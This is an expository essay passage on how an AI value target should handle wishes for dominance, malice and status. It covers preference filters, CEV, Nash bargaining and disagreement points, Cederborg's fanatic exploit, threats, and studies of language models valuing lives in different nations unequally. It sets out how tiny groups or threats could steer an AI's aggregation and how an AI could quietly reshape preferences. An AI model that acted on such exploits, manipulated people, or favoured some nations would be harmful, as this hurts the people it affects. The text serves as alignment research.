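If an AI counts wishes to dominate, a large group's wish can win simply because the group is large. Suppose 100 million people want their nation to rule a neighbouring nation of 10 million. Each of them would gain 1 unit from the conquest, and each of their neighbours would lose 8. The gains total 100 million and the losses 80 million, so an AI that counted every wish would back the conquest. If it ignored the wish to rule, it would count only the neighbours' losses.

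### Harsanyi's case against counting malice

The best-known argument for filtering preferences is in John Harsanyi's *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). Harsanyi judged a society by how far it satisfies its members' "true" preferences rather than the ones they express. True preferences are very close to what people would want after ideal reflection. He excluded some of these too, including any that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

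His reason was that utilitarians help other people out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else. The malicious person remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of their personality doesn't count. If an Ardan hates Berans, an AI built on this principle would still give weight to the Ardan's health and schooling, but none to the hatred.

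The filter is more important because Harsanyi measured how much people want something partly by the risks they will take to get it. By this measure, someone who risked death escaping from a despotic government to go to university must want an education very much, so society should give that wish high priority. But soldiers who would gladly die for their nation's supremacy must also want it extremely strongly, so without a filter the most fanatical people would have the most influence.

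The philosopher Robert Goodin (2010) argues in *Laundering preferences* that a theory based only on amounts of satisfaction can't distinguish between the satisfaction a starving person gets from being better fed and the satisfaction he gets from having his sadism indulged.

### Wishes about what other people get

Wanting to rule is not always malicious, since a people might want to govern its neighbours kindly. Ronald Dworkin made a distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that would also exclude this kind of wish. He separated personal preferences, about what people get themselves, from external preferences, about what other people get. If a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, a swimmer's wish for the pool is personal, while the same wish from a neighbour who never swims but admires athletes is external. If the town counts both, the swimmers benefit from the neighbour's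 wish on top of their own, which Dworkin considered a form of double counting. His harsher example was a racist's wish that scarce medicine go to a white patient before a black patient who needs it more.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that this is not double counting, because the neighbour has one wish and the town counts it once. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, but the black patient's chance of getting the medicine would still depend on how many people despised him.

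Dworkin's filter excludes too much. It would leave out a father's wish for his daughter to be healthy, which is external because it is about what she gets. The table compares the two filters on several kinds of wishes.

| Wish | Excluding only malice and envy | Excluding all external preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Parents want their daughter to be healthy | Counts | Excluded, though the daughter's own wish counts |
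| A people wants to govern itself | Counts | Counts, as each citizen's wish about their own life |
| A people wants the largest economy in the world | Counts if the motive is pride rather than envy | Counts only as a wish for more income |
| A people wants to rule its neighbours kindly | Probably counts | Excluded |
| A people wants an old enemy to go hungry | Excluded | Excluded |

Almost every wish discussed so far is partly about other members of one's group, so a filter on all external preferences would exclude most wishes that express group loyalty, including the peaceful ones. Richard Arneson's account of welfare, as Voorhoeve describes it, has a similar effect because it counts only ideally rational preferences that concern the person who has them.

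Some wishes look personal but depend on external ones. Dworkin's example was a white student who prefers a segregated law school out of contempt for black people. The student wants something for their own surroundings, but would not want it without the contempt. The legal scholar Howard Chang discusses such personal preferences under a separate heading in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000). A nationalist whose only request is to hear one language in the street may have a wish that depends on an external one in the same way.

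### A carnival that both peoples would send to the wrong country

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that wishes about other people's lives can make individual rights conflict with unanimous agreement. In his example, a prude and a libertine disagree over who, if anyone, should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and the same conflict can arise when the two parties are peoples rather than individuals.

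Suppose a rowdy carnival can visit Arda, Bera, or neither. Ardans are strict and would like it to visit neither, but they would rather put up with it themselves than let it corrupt the Berans. Berans would enjoy the carnival, but they would enjoy even more seeing the Ardans forced to loosen up.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardans | No carnival | Carnival in Arda | Carnival in Bera |
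| Berans | Carnival in Arda | Carnival in Bera | No carnival |

If each people has the right to decide whether the carnival comes to its own country, Ardans will refuse it and Berans will accept it, so it will go to Bera. Yet both peoples would rather it went to Arda. Sending it there would override the Ardans' right to keep it out, and having no carnival would override the Berans' right to let it in. Every outcome therefore violates either somebody's rights or a unanimous preference.

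Filtering out external preferences solves the problem. Ardans want no carnival for Arda and Berans want one for Bera, so the carnival goes to Bera and both get what they want for themselves. But the AI has then chosen an outcome that both peoples like less than another one. Anyone who thinks an AI should never do this has to reject the filter, at least in this case.

### The waste in contests for rank

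A different argument for restraint applies even to people who feel no ill will toward their rivals. In *Relative Preferences*, the legal scholar Richard McAdams (1992) examined the desire to have more wealth or status than others. The gain from spending on such a desire depends entirely on how much rivals spend. Suppose two nations each have 100 and can spend 20 on monuments to outshine the other. If both build, neither outshines the other, and each has only 80 left for everything else.

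People who compete for status also tend to give up things that others can't see, such as safety or leisure, to buy things that others will notice. McAdams compared laws against such spending to an arms control treaty, which saves both sides the cost of matching each other. Governments can also tax the spending, or require a minimum of the goods that people neglect. McAdams applied the same reasoning to groups, and argued that laws against discrimination can reduce the waste from competition for status between them.

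McAdams allowed an exception for narrow cases where competing for position brings people's effort closer to the level that is best for society. Two nations racing to produce a vaccine might be an example, if ordinary rewards would have led both to put in too little effort.

This argument is often a good reason to limit a contest, but not to ignore the wish behind it. McAdams accepted that satisfying a desire for rank is good in itself, and still found that competing for rank can leave society worse off. An AI could count every citizen's wish for a grander capital and still conclude that both nations should stop building. But where the larger nation's gains from conquering its smaller neighbour exceed the losses, the AI would oppose the conquest only if it also filtered out wishes for dominance.

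### Why malice and pride look alike

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked how AI should treat these motives. He cautiously accepted Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, but found pride and envy harder because they work the same way mathematically as malice does.

Suppose Alice's own wellbeing is w_A and Bob's is w_B. She cares about Bob's wellbeing with weight C, which is negative if she wishes him ill. She also cares about being ahead of him, with a weight k that combines her pride in being ahead with her envy at being behind. Her satisfaction is then

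U = w_A + C × w_B + k × (w_A − w_B) = (1 + k) × w_A + (C − k) × w_B

Alice's choices show only how she trades off her own wellbeing against Bob's. That tradeoff depends on the ratio (C − k)/(1 + k), which can be the same for people with quite different C and k.

| Alice's character | C | k | U | Effect on her of Bob gaining 1, relative to gaining 1 herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | w_A | 0 |
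| Caring and competitive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 w_A | 0 |
| Malicious | −0.5 | 0 | w_A − 0.5 w_B | −0.5 |
| Competitive | 0 | 1 | 2 w_A − w_B | −0.5 |
| Caring but very competitive | 0.5 | 2 | 3 w_A − 1.5 w_B | −0.5 |

A caring and competitive Alice behaves exactly like an indifferent one because her concern for Bob and her wish to beat him cancel out. This leaves only her own satisfaction multiplied by 1.5, which does not change any of her choices. In the last three rows, Alice would always give up 1 unit of her own satisfaction to lower Bob's by more than 2, whether she hates him or is fond of him and desperate to win. The comparison coefficient r is the figure in the last column with its sign reversed, so we cannot tell from a measured r of 0.5 which motive a group has.

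A filter has to treat these people differently. If it removes only malice, the malicious Alice is left with w_A, while the competitive Alice keeps all of her wish for Bob to do worse. If it also removes comparison, the caring and competitive Alice is left with w_A + 0.5 w_B. The AI should then help Bob on her behalf, but not on behalf of the indifferent Alice, even though it has never seen the two act differently.

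An AI could separate some of these cases by looking at choices about hidden benefits. Pride and envy usually concern things people can see, such as possessions and status, while care and malice also concern what nobody sees. If Bob had a painful illness that he kept secret, a caring Alice who found out would want it cured however competitive she was, since a cure would not affect his visible standing. A malicious Alice would want the pain to continue. Nations seldom face such clear choices, and people who knew about the filter would have a reason to present a wish to dominate as a need for security.

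Even an AI that could identify pride perfectly might do harm by ignoring it. In 2019, Stuart Russell pointed out that pride and envy are tied to self-esteem, which people draw partly from the groups they belong to, as Tajfel and Turner also argued. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he still listed the preferences of evil individuals, relative preferences and positional goods among the open research problems.

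### Where to draw the line

Harsanyi listed motives to exclude but gave no general test. He acknowledged that Leonard Nelson, an earlier philosopher who wanted to respect only people's legitimate interests, had no clear way to tell which interests were legitimate. An AI's developers would have to decide whether wanting to convert foreigners to one's own faith is generosity or domination, and they might well judge such cases in their own nation's favour.

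But an AI that counts every wish is also making a choice, one that favours large groups and people with extreme wishes. A filter can be useful without a complete theory of which wishes to exclude. It could exclude the wish to rule unwilling people by force and still count the disputed cases.

A stricter filter that removed all comparison would exclude a small country's hope of winning the World Cup, and it might also exclude just complaints. Suppose Arda seized half of Bera's farmland a generation ago, and Berans now resent the Ardans' wealth and want them to have less. Resentment is on Harsanyi's list, yet the Berans have a good case for getting their land back. An AI could return the land because Arda took it, whether or not anyone resented the loss. To do so, its value target would need to include principles of justice as well as people's wishes.

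An AI that excludes wishes for dominance can still end up counting the feelings they cause. The economist Ng argued that social evaluation should ignore altruism and malice when they are "non-affective", meaning that they go beyond any effect on the person's own welfare. His rule still counts the feelings themselves. If each of the 100 million would-be conquerors lost 1 in wellbeing from the misery of having no empire, conquest would again produce the higher total. To reject it, the AI would have to disregard real suffering or relieve it another way. It could try to change what these people want, but Russell warned that a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An AI that quietly talked a nation out of its ambitions would be manipulating it, even if the result was peace.

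People might also refuse to accept an AI that gave no weight to something they cared about. Whether they do depends largely on what they expect to happen otherwise. Suppose ruling the others is worth 10 to a nation, being ruled is worth −20, and one of five equally strong nations is sure to end up ruling the rest. Each nation can then expect 1/5 × 10 − 4/5 × 20, which is −14. An AI that ignored all five wishes for dominance would leave each nation at 0, so they should all welcome it. A nation would do better to refuse only if its chance of winning were above two-thirds. Unfortunately, the nation with the most advanced AI is the most likely to believe its chance is that high, and is also the best able to refuse.

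### What developers' rules say about power

Some developers publish rules on how their models should treat attempts to gain power. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 forbids them from ever helping any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections or other checks still limit them, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution also acknowledges that people seek power and advantage legitimately all the time in politics and business.

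OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, has some similar provisions. Its late 2025 version prohibits using the models for persecution, genocide or mass surveillance. It also commits OpenAI not to let anyone use them to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

These rules restrict what a model may help people do, whereas Harsanyi's filter concerns which wishes should count when someone decides what the world ought to be like. Under the rules, a politician who wants to rule the neighbouring countries can still get help with a speech on school reform, and a nation that wants the world's largest economy can use the models to build one. Applying the rules this way doesn't require guessing anyone's motives, which is a real advantage because malice and pride can look so alike. But the rules do not specify how an AI choosing between possible futures should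 weigh a wish for dominance, and they leave the model to decide much of what counts as "illegitimate".

### Whether models value all peoples equally

Filtering people's wishes would not be enough if the AI itself favoured some nations. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found signs of this in language models. They made the models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in two countries. From these choices they estimated how much a model valued N lives in each country, using the formula U = a × ln(N) + b, and calculated how many lives in one country it would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States.

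The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o the same 11 countries but let it answer that it had no preference. It chose that answer for every pair, and the inequality returned when they removed the option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that, when asked to state their preferences and allowed to be neutral, they gave neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time. One of the original researchers reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering.

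However, a neutral answer does not prove that a model is impartial. In a later version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues note that models deny ranking lives when asked directly. "No preference" could be another such denial, so a model's behavior is better evidence.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that seven newer models still ranked outcomes consistently, including lives saved in different countries. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Work for an outcome the model had ranked high beat work for one it had ranked low 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time, so they could do better. The rankings do not seem to act as goals that the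 models work harder to achieve.

A model can still treat nations unequally without pursuing a goal, for example when it decides who gets something. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) looked at how models share out academic resources. Some favoured people from poorer countries, apparently because they took the country as a sign of need. Two smaller models more often favoured people from the richer "Global North", Gemma 85 percent of the time and Llama 70 percent. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) cites an earlier study of choices about whom to save, in which nationality influenced Llama, Mistral and Qwen models more than age or gender did.

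The question closest to dominance is which country a model would rather see gain influence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* asks newer models this question, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) report clear differences in which countries the models favour. But the test again makes them choose, drops refusals and switches off extended reasoning, so it probably overstates how partial they would be if they could think first or decline to answer.

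Developers can retrain a model whose preferences they dislike. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer as a simulated citizens' assembly would, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. They built the simulated citizens from United States census data. An assembly for choices between nations would need members from all of those nations.

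## Acting only on agreement, or bargaining between groups

Whoever decides which wishes an AI should ignore gains power over the people who have those wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) looked for advice that he could give al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and that they might also give him. Neither side would accept a list of the other's moral principles, but both might agree to consult the wishes all of humanity would have after ideal reflection. An AI could do this without excluding any wish in advance, either by acting only on what people agree in wanting or by letting representatives of each person or group negotiate.

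### How wishes add up or cancel

An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would look for coherence among the wishes people would have after ideal reflection. A wish gains coherence as more people actively share it and hold it more strongly, and loses coherence as more people actively oppose it. A wish counts for less if it is "muddled", meaning that it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one. It also counts for less if it has "spread", meaning that the person's reflection could easily have ended somewhere else. CEV is not a majority vote, because strength and clarity matter as well as numbers. Yudkowsky thought that a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.

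He expected kind wishes to count for more when everyone's wishes are added together. Indians who hate Pakistan and Pakistanis who hate India want opposite things, so their wishes cancel out. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, and the wishes of people like them reinforce one another "like the photons in a laser".

Wishes for dominance between equal groups cancel in the same way. Suppose Arda and Bera, two of the invented nations from earlier, have equal populations, and after ideal reflection each still wants to rule the other. Every Ardan's wish for Ardan rule meets an equally strong Beran wish against it, so the AI helps neither side. The partial wishes behind these wishes for dominance can survive. Ardans want Ardan children to be healthy, and Berans want the same for theirs. Even if they are rivals, both can support a plan that makes all the children healthier, as long as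 their comparison coefficient, r, is below 1. A plan to help only Ardan children would meet more resistance, because every unit Ardans gained would leave Berans worse off by r.

But hostile wishes cancel completely only when the rivals are evenly matched. India has more than five times as many people as Pakistan, so if every person counts equally and feels equally strongly, most of the Indian hostility remains. Hatred, like love, also adds up when several peoples direct it at the same target. If Ardans and Berans both despise Corans, their wishes to see Cora humbled add together.

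### Making it easier to block than to create

Yudkowsky's main protection against this is to make agreement easier to block than to create. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and more agreement to steer towards a more specific future. His reason was the risk of error. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would hugely value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake now.

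He gave no formula, but a simple one shows what such a rule can do. Suppose the AI carries out a plan only if total support for it is more than b times total opposition. In the earlier example of 100 million people who want to rule 10 million neighbours, support is 100 million and opposition is 80 million, so the conquest goes ahead if b is 1 but not if b is 2. The larger nation would need more than 160 million people for the conquest to go ahead at b = 2, and more than 800 million at b = 10. A higher b makes it harder for a majority to tyrannize a minority, but a large enough majority can still do it.

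A high value of b also lets spiteful groups block large benefits to others. Suppose the AI could cure a disease among the 10 million, which is worth 8 to each of them, and 10 million spiteful neighbours each have an objection of strength 1. Support is 80 million and opposition only 10 million, yet at b = 10 the neighbours can stop the cure. In the experiments with football fans, people were more willing to withhold a benefit from a traditional enemy than to harm one, and an easy block lets them withhold it. Ideal reflection might remove such petty spite, but if it doesn't, the rule that protects a small nation from conquest also lets its enemies deny it a cure.

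### A large majority against a small group

The hard case for CEV is a wish to dominate others that nearly everyone shares except the victims. Yudkowsky admitted it was "a real possibility" that, if 80 percent of humanity agreed on one set of wishes and 20 percent on another, the larger group would vote to disenfranchise the smaller. A majority might also let anyone with enough computing power create innocent conscious beings and torture them, since most voters would lose nothing by it. Even a majority that isn't cruel can do harm by banning things that it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in the Forethought essay on compromise.

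Yudkowsky also came to doubt the blocking rule while he was writing. If every change needs broad agreement, humanity could get stuck with the programmers' first design, so he thought a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite the whole procedure. But a majority with that power could take away the minority's ability to block changes.

When asked about such outcomes, Yudkowsky refused to write in a bill of rights. He thought this would amount to deciding for humanity, which he would not want the al-Qaeda programmers to do, and he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he wrote down ten. He guessed that people would adopt a bill of rights themselves after reflection. The programmers could also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who could approve or reject the outcome but not change it. A small nation's protection would therefore depend on the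 character of the majority or, failing that, of one judge.

A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds a check by the people who contributed to building the AI. The AI first works out the CEV of everyone alive, then works out whether the contributors, after reflection, would approve the result. If they would reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's character that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors would reject that too, the AI shuts down. People whose wishes the AI leaves out have little ground for complaint, because they would have done the same to others.

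This protects a minority only if the contributors sympathize with it. If Ardans build the AI and want to rule Bera, a check by Ardans does not protect Berans. The second attempt might not help them either, since Ardans who want to rule Bera kindly do care about Beran welfare.

Arbital also says that the AI should leave a matter alone where people's wishes don't cohere. It would stop a rogue AI from killing everyone but would not choose anyone's pizza toppings. If it found no agreement even about being killed, the programmers should suspect they had defined reflection badly.

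But leaving a matter alone is not neutral between nations. If Arda already rules Bera, an AI that stays out of their quarrel leaves Arda in charge. If Arda merely has the stronger army, the AI leaves it free to invade, unless enough people agree that the AI should prevent invasions. Under any rule that requires agreement, how well a group does depends heavily on what happens if no agreement is reached.

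### What happens if talks fail

The disagreement point is what happens to each party if a negotiation fails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give two reasons why it matters. No party will accept a deal that leaves it worse off than the disagreement point, and a party that gains little from a deal is in a stronger position than one that needs it badly. Their paper is about a person unsure which moral theory is right and treats the theories as the bargainers, but its mathematics comes from bargaining between people.

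The standard solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, is to choose the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Here u is what a party gets from the deal and d is what it gets if talks fail. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, one plan is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, another is worth the reverse, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to each. The parties can also agree to choose between plans by lottery. The table applies these numbers to Arda and Bera, with four different disagreement points.

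| If talks fail, Arda gets | If talks fail, Bera gets | Arda's result from the deal | Bera's result from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| 0 | −3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the product is 0.49 for the compromise and 0 for either one-sided plan, so the nations compromise. In the second row, Arda would do fairly well without a deal, so Bera has to offer it more. They settle on a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the compromise and a one-third chance of Arda's plan. In the last two rows, Arda would do no better without a deal than in the first row, but Bera would do much worse. If Bera would lose 3 without a deal, Arda gets its own plan in full.

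An AI that negotiates on behalf of groups needs a disagreement point, the outcome that applies if they reach no agreement, and somebody has to choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list several candidates, including the worst available outcome for each party, "doing nothing", and a random dictator, where a party drawn by lot gets its favourite option. Drawing lots gives the most leverage to whoever would do the most harm after winning, though it looks fair because nobody's chance depends on power or wealth.

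### A parliament that bargains over a lottery

In 2009, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that a person unsure about morality should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates. As *Moral Uncertainty* explains, the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) sets out a specific version based on proportional chances. Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) borrows the idea, with delegates who represent people instead of theories.

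The imaginary lottery gives minorities some influence. If delegates knew the largest bloc would win, a bloc of 51 percent would have no reason to offer the rest anything. Delegates instead bargain as though a bloc of 10 percent had a 10 percent chance of getting its way, which gives the others a reason to make a deal with it. In Arbital's example, people who care strongly about animals can use most of their influence to protect them. A small nation could do the same for its independence and give up its say on matters it cares about less.

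*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows that the same lottery gives power to people who want others to suffer. In the thought experiment, a tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and sincerely want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics' delegates will vote for the maximum punishment, and all the delegates must bargain as if this had a small chance of winning. The fanatics would give up that small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates would rather accept the lesser punishment than risk the maximum, so most of them agree to vote for it, and it wins. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, because a sufficiently clever AI can always think of a far worse maximum.

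Suppose that the fanatics are 1 percent of the population. A world of their choosing would be worth −1,000 to everyone else, and everyone else values a world of their own choosing at 1. If the fallback is the wish of one randomly chosen person, the 99 percent can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

If the 1 percent were merely selfish and would leave the others with nothing, the others could expect 0.99 from a failure of talks, so the 1 percent could demand concessions worth at most 0.01 from each of them. The fanatics could demand a world worth almost −9.01 to each of the others, far worse than nothing, and the 99 percent would still prefer it to a failure of talks.

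The next table shows how the others' prospects depend on the number of fanatics and on how bad their chosen world would be.

| Fanatics' share of the population | Their world is worth −100 to others | −1,000 | −1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −0.01 | −9.01 | −9,999 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.90 | −0.001 | −999 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 1.00 | Just below 0 |

Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He wrote that if 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they can "steal the entire future". This is because the others expect −0.01 if talks fail (the first entry in the table), so they would rather hand over everything and be left with 0. He added that anyone who could not reliably see this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Cederborg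 points out on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody noticed it for over a decade, which is a good reason to suspect that other proposals have undiscovered flaws.

It is less certain how bad the final deal would be. The disagreement point sets the worst terms the 99 percent would accept, but they might get better ones. If the fanatics' satisfaction rises in exact proportion to other people's suffering, they will not settle for less than the lottery offers them, and the others end up at −9.01. But if a mild punishment would please the fanatics nearly as much as the maximum, the others could get them to settle for something much less terrible.

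A figure of 1 percent is not unreasonably high, at least before ideal reflection, because more than a tenth of respondents in every country surveyed about eternal punishment gave the most extreme answers.

Wishes to rule are usually less extreme than this, but a random draw rewards them too. In the earlier example, five equal nations valued ruling at 10, being ruled at −20 and equality at 0. All five wanted to rule, but all would gladly have settled for equality. If instead only Arda wants to rule and the others would choose equality, Arda expects 2 from the draw and each of the others expects −4. The others would then be willing to pay Arda not to rule them, while a nation that had never wanted to rule anyone would receive no such payment.

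Cederborg concludes more broadly that any AI built to do what a group wants is dangerous to the individuals in it, because each person has almost no influence over which of billions of other people's wishes about them the AI adopts. The thought experiment does not show this for every such AI. Under Yudkowsky's original blocking rule, for example, the 99 percent could block the fanatics. But the complaint applies to CEV when 80 percent of humanity can disenfranchise the other 20 percent.

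### Threats

Cederborg's fanatics want to hurt people, but others may threaten harm they have no desire to cause. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. An ordinary trade leaves both sides better off by their own standards, but a threat can leave one side worse off than if the two had never met.

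Threats could destroy most of what groups would otherwise gain by trading with each other. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this could happen even if people spent only a small fraction of the world's resources on carrying them out, because harm may matter more than benefit or take fewer resources to produce. For instance, if a unit of resources could do 100 times as much harm as good, the harm done with 1 percent of all resources would outweigh the good done with the other 99 percent.

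Threats do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with scruples are less likely to make threats, and can lose most of their resources to people without scruples. This happens to Bera in the bargaining table if its loss of 3 is a punishment that Arda threatens to inflict. Arda gets everything it wants without having to carry out the threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely, and that there is little public writing about them, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

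### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to choose a safer fallback. If the AI did nothing when talks failed, and this were worth 0 to everyone, the fanatics could no longer use the prospect of hell as leverage. But if every party must consent to a deal, the fanatics could still demand nearly all of the others' gains in return for their consent, because they gain nothing from the world the others want and so lose nothing by refusing. Doing nothing may also be unsafe. Yudkowsky expected a careless AI project to destroy humanity if nobody built a safe superintelligence first.

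Another possible fallback gives each party a share of resources instead of a chance of total control. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version of this for moral theories. Each theory gets a share of a person's resources in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. If groups received shares of the world's resources in proportion to their numbers, the 99 percent would keep 99 percent of them whatever the fanatics did. But this works only if no group can use its share to attack the others, which would require something like a reliable world police force.

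Somebody also has to set the shares. A commenter on Arbital objected that giving every living person equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, making it a poor way to avoid a fight over AI. A nation with a long lead in AI might object for the same reason. The AI could negotiate as if the fallback were fair, but this would not change what the leading nation could do if it walked out.

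Cederborg's own proposed fix gives people a veto over what others want done to them. The AI would count a wish about Steve, who could be anybody, only if the wish expressed concern for Steve's wellbeing or Steve approved of the AI counting it. The fanatics' wish to hurt him meets neither condition, so their delegates could no longer present the maximum punishment as a possible result. Arda's wish to rule unwilling Berans would also fail, unless Ardans wanted to rule Berans for the Berans' own good.

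That exception is a serious weakness. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that torture will save a heretic's soul, or an empire that its rule improves its subjects. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of "concern for wellbeing" to rule out the punishments in the thought experiment, but to apply that reading, the AI would need a standard of wellbeing that the inquisitor does not share.

The veto can also block reasonable wishes. A murder victim's family may want the murderer in prison for other people's safety, not for the murderer's sake. The murderer would probably not approve, so the AI would have to ignore the family's wish. It is also unclear which wishes count as being about someone else. If Ardans want to be richer than Berans, their wish is partly about how much Berans have, so Berans might be able to veto it. And since only people whose wishes the AI consults have a veto, people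 who do not yet exist would be unprotected. Fanatics who were prevented from harming existing heretics could still ask the AI to create new ones to harm.

Yudkowsky had already objected in 2004 to a different individual scheme, in which the AI would follow each person's wishes separately. He argued that humanity can start with a collective procedure and later decide to protect individuals, but if it starts with separate individuals, it may have no way to correct a mistake in the rules. In his example, an AI that followed only a baby's wishes might turn it into something that never became an ordinary human being, because it is the parents who wish for it to grow up. Cederborg's rule avoids this because it counts the parents' concern. But programmers still choose the veto for everybody, and it excludes some wishes in advance, which both procedures were meant to avoid.

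A third repair is to bargain as if nobody had made threats. The AI could predict what each group would do if talks failed and that group had no hope of influencing anyone, and use that as the disagreement point. If Arda would then have no reason to hurt Bera, the last two rows of the bargaining table become the same as the first, and each nation gets 0.7. Arbital proposes something similar for the contributors' check, with the AI removing any concern about passing the check from the wishes it is working out.

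Ignoring threats does nothing about Cederborg's fanatics, because they would hurt the heretics even if it won them no concessions. It could also encourage real hatred. A government that knew the AI would ignore bluffs could raise its children to want an enemy's ruin for its own sake, and the AI would have to count the children's wish. It can also be hard to tell a threat from an ordinary refusal. If Bera closes its ports until Arda lowers its tariffs, it may be trying to hurt Arda or declining to trade on poor terms.

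Groups that can act outside the negotiation may carry out their threats against those who refuse to give in, so that others take them seriously next time. A law against threats, enforced by an AI, would be better protection, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that all sides would agree to it or that it would last. Groups that expect to gain from threats have an obvious reason to reject it.

In the example of the five nations, fair shares combined with a veto would at least mean that a nation gains nothing by being ambitious. If talks failed, Arda would keep its own fifth of the resources and rule nobody, so the others would have no reason to offer it anything in return for restraint. But a nation strong enough to conquer the rest might want more than a fifth. To persuade it to accept the arrangement without giving in to threats, the others would have to offer something it values and they can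 easily spare.

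## Private virtual worlds in which a group can rule

If Ardans could rule a simulated world full of obedient foreigners, real foreigners, such as the Berans, would lose nothing. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) proposed something close to this in *Personal Universes*. Each person would get a private virtual world, a simulation cut off from everyone else's.

### One universe per person

Yampolskiy splits the problem of aligning AI with humanity into three tasks: finding out what each person wants, combining those wants in a way everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that the first task will be solved and leaves the third aside. He focuses on the second, which he thinks is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests.

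Yampolskiy proposes that an AI make a separate simulated universe for each person rather than try to reconcile everyone's values. The AI would keep adjusting each universe to what that person would want after ideal reflection, a kind of individual coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). People could enter with their ordinary bodies, which robots would look after, or as software copies of themselves. Nobody inside could tell the simulation from the physical world. Its other inhabitants would be like computer-controlled characters in a video game. Yampolskiy also calls them philosophical zombies, meaning beings that behave just like people but feel nothing.

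Another superintelligent AI would run the physical world beneath these universes, like an operating system, and give each universe resources that no other universe needs. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such universes.

A user could be a king, a slave or "a malevolent actor", and the universe need not be fair. Users could visit each other's universes, and several could share one if they agreed on its values. A shared universe would suit each of them less well, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option. He also suggests making users forget that their world is simulated, because believing that nothing around them is real may cause them to suffer.

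Private virtual worlds would settle many quarrels. Two peoples who each want to live alone in the same ancestral valley could each have an exact virtual copy of it, provided they were willing to accept a copy.

But Yampolskiy makes an exception. He claims that the scheme is better for everyone "not valuing decreasing quality of value alignment for other agents", so it may fail people who want others to have lives that suit them less well. The exception covers spiteful people, but also people with positional wishes. Suppose everybody's universe is worth 100 to them, and one man has a comparison coefficient, r, of 0.5. His satisfaction is only 50, and since his own universe is already perfect, his satisfaction can rise only if other people's universes get worse.

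The exception also covers wishes to dominate real people. An Ardan who wants the Berans to obey does not want them living in universes of their own choosing. The exception therefore covers most of the wishes that are hardest to combine, unless the people who have them would accept an imitation.

### An experience or a fact

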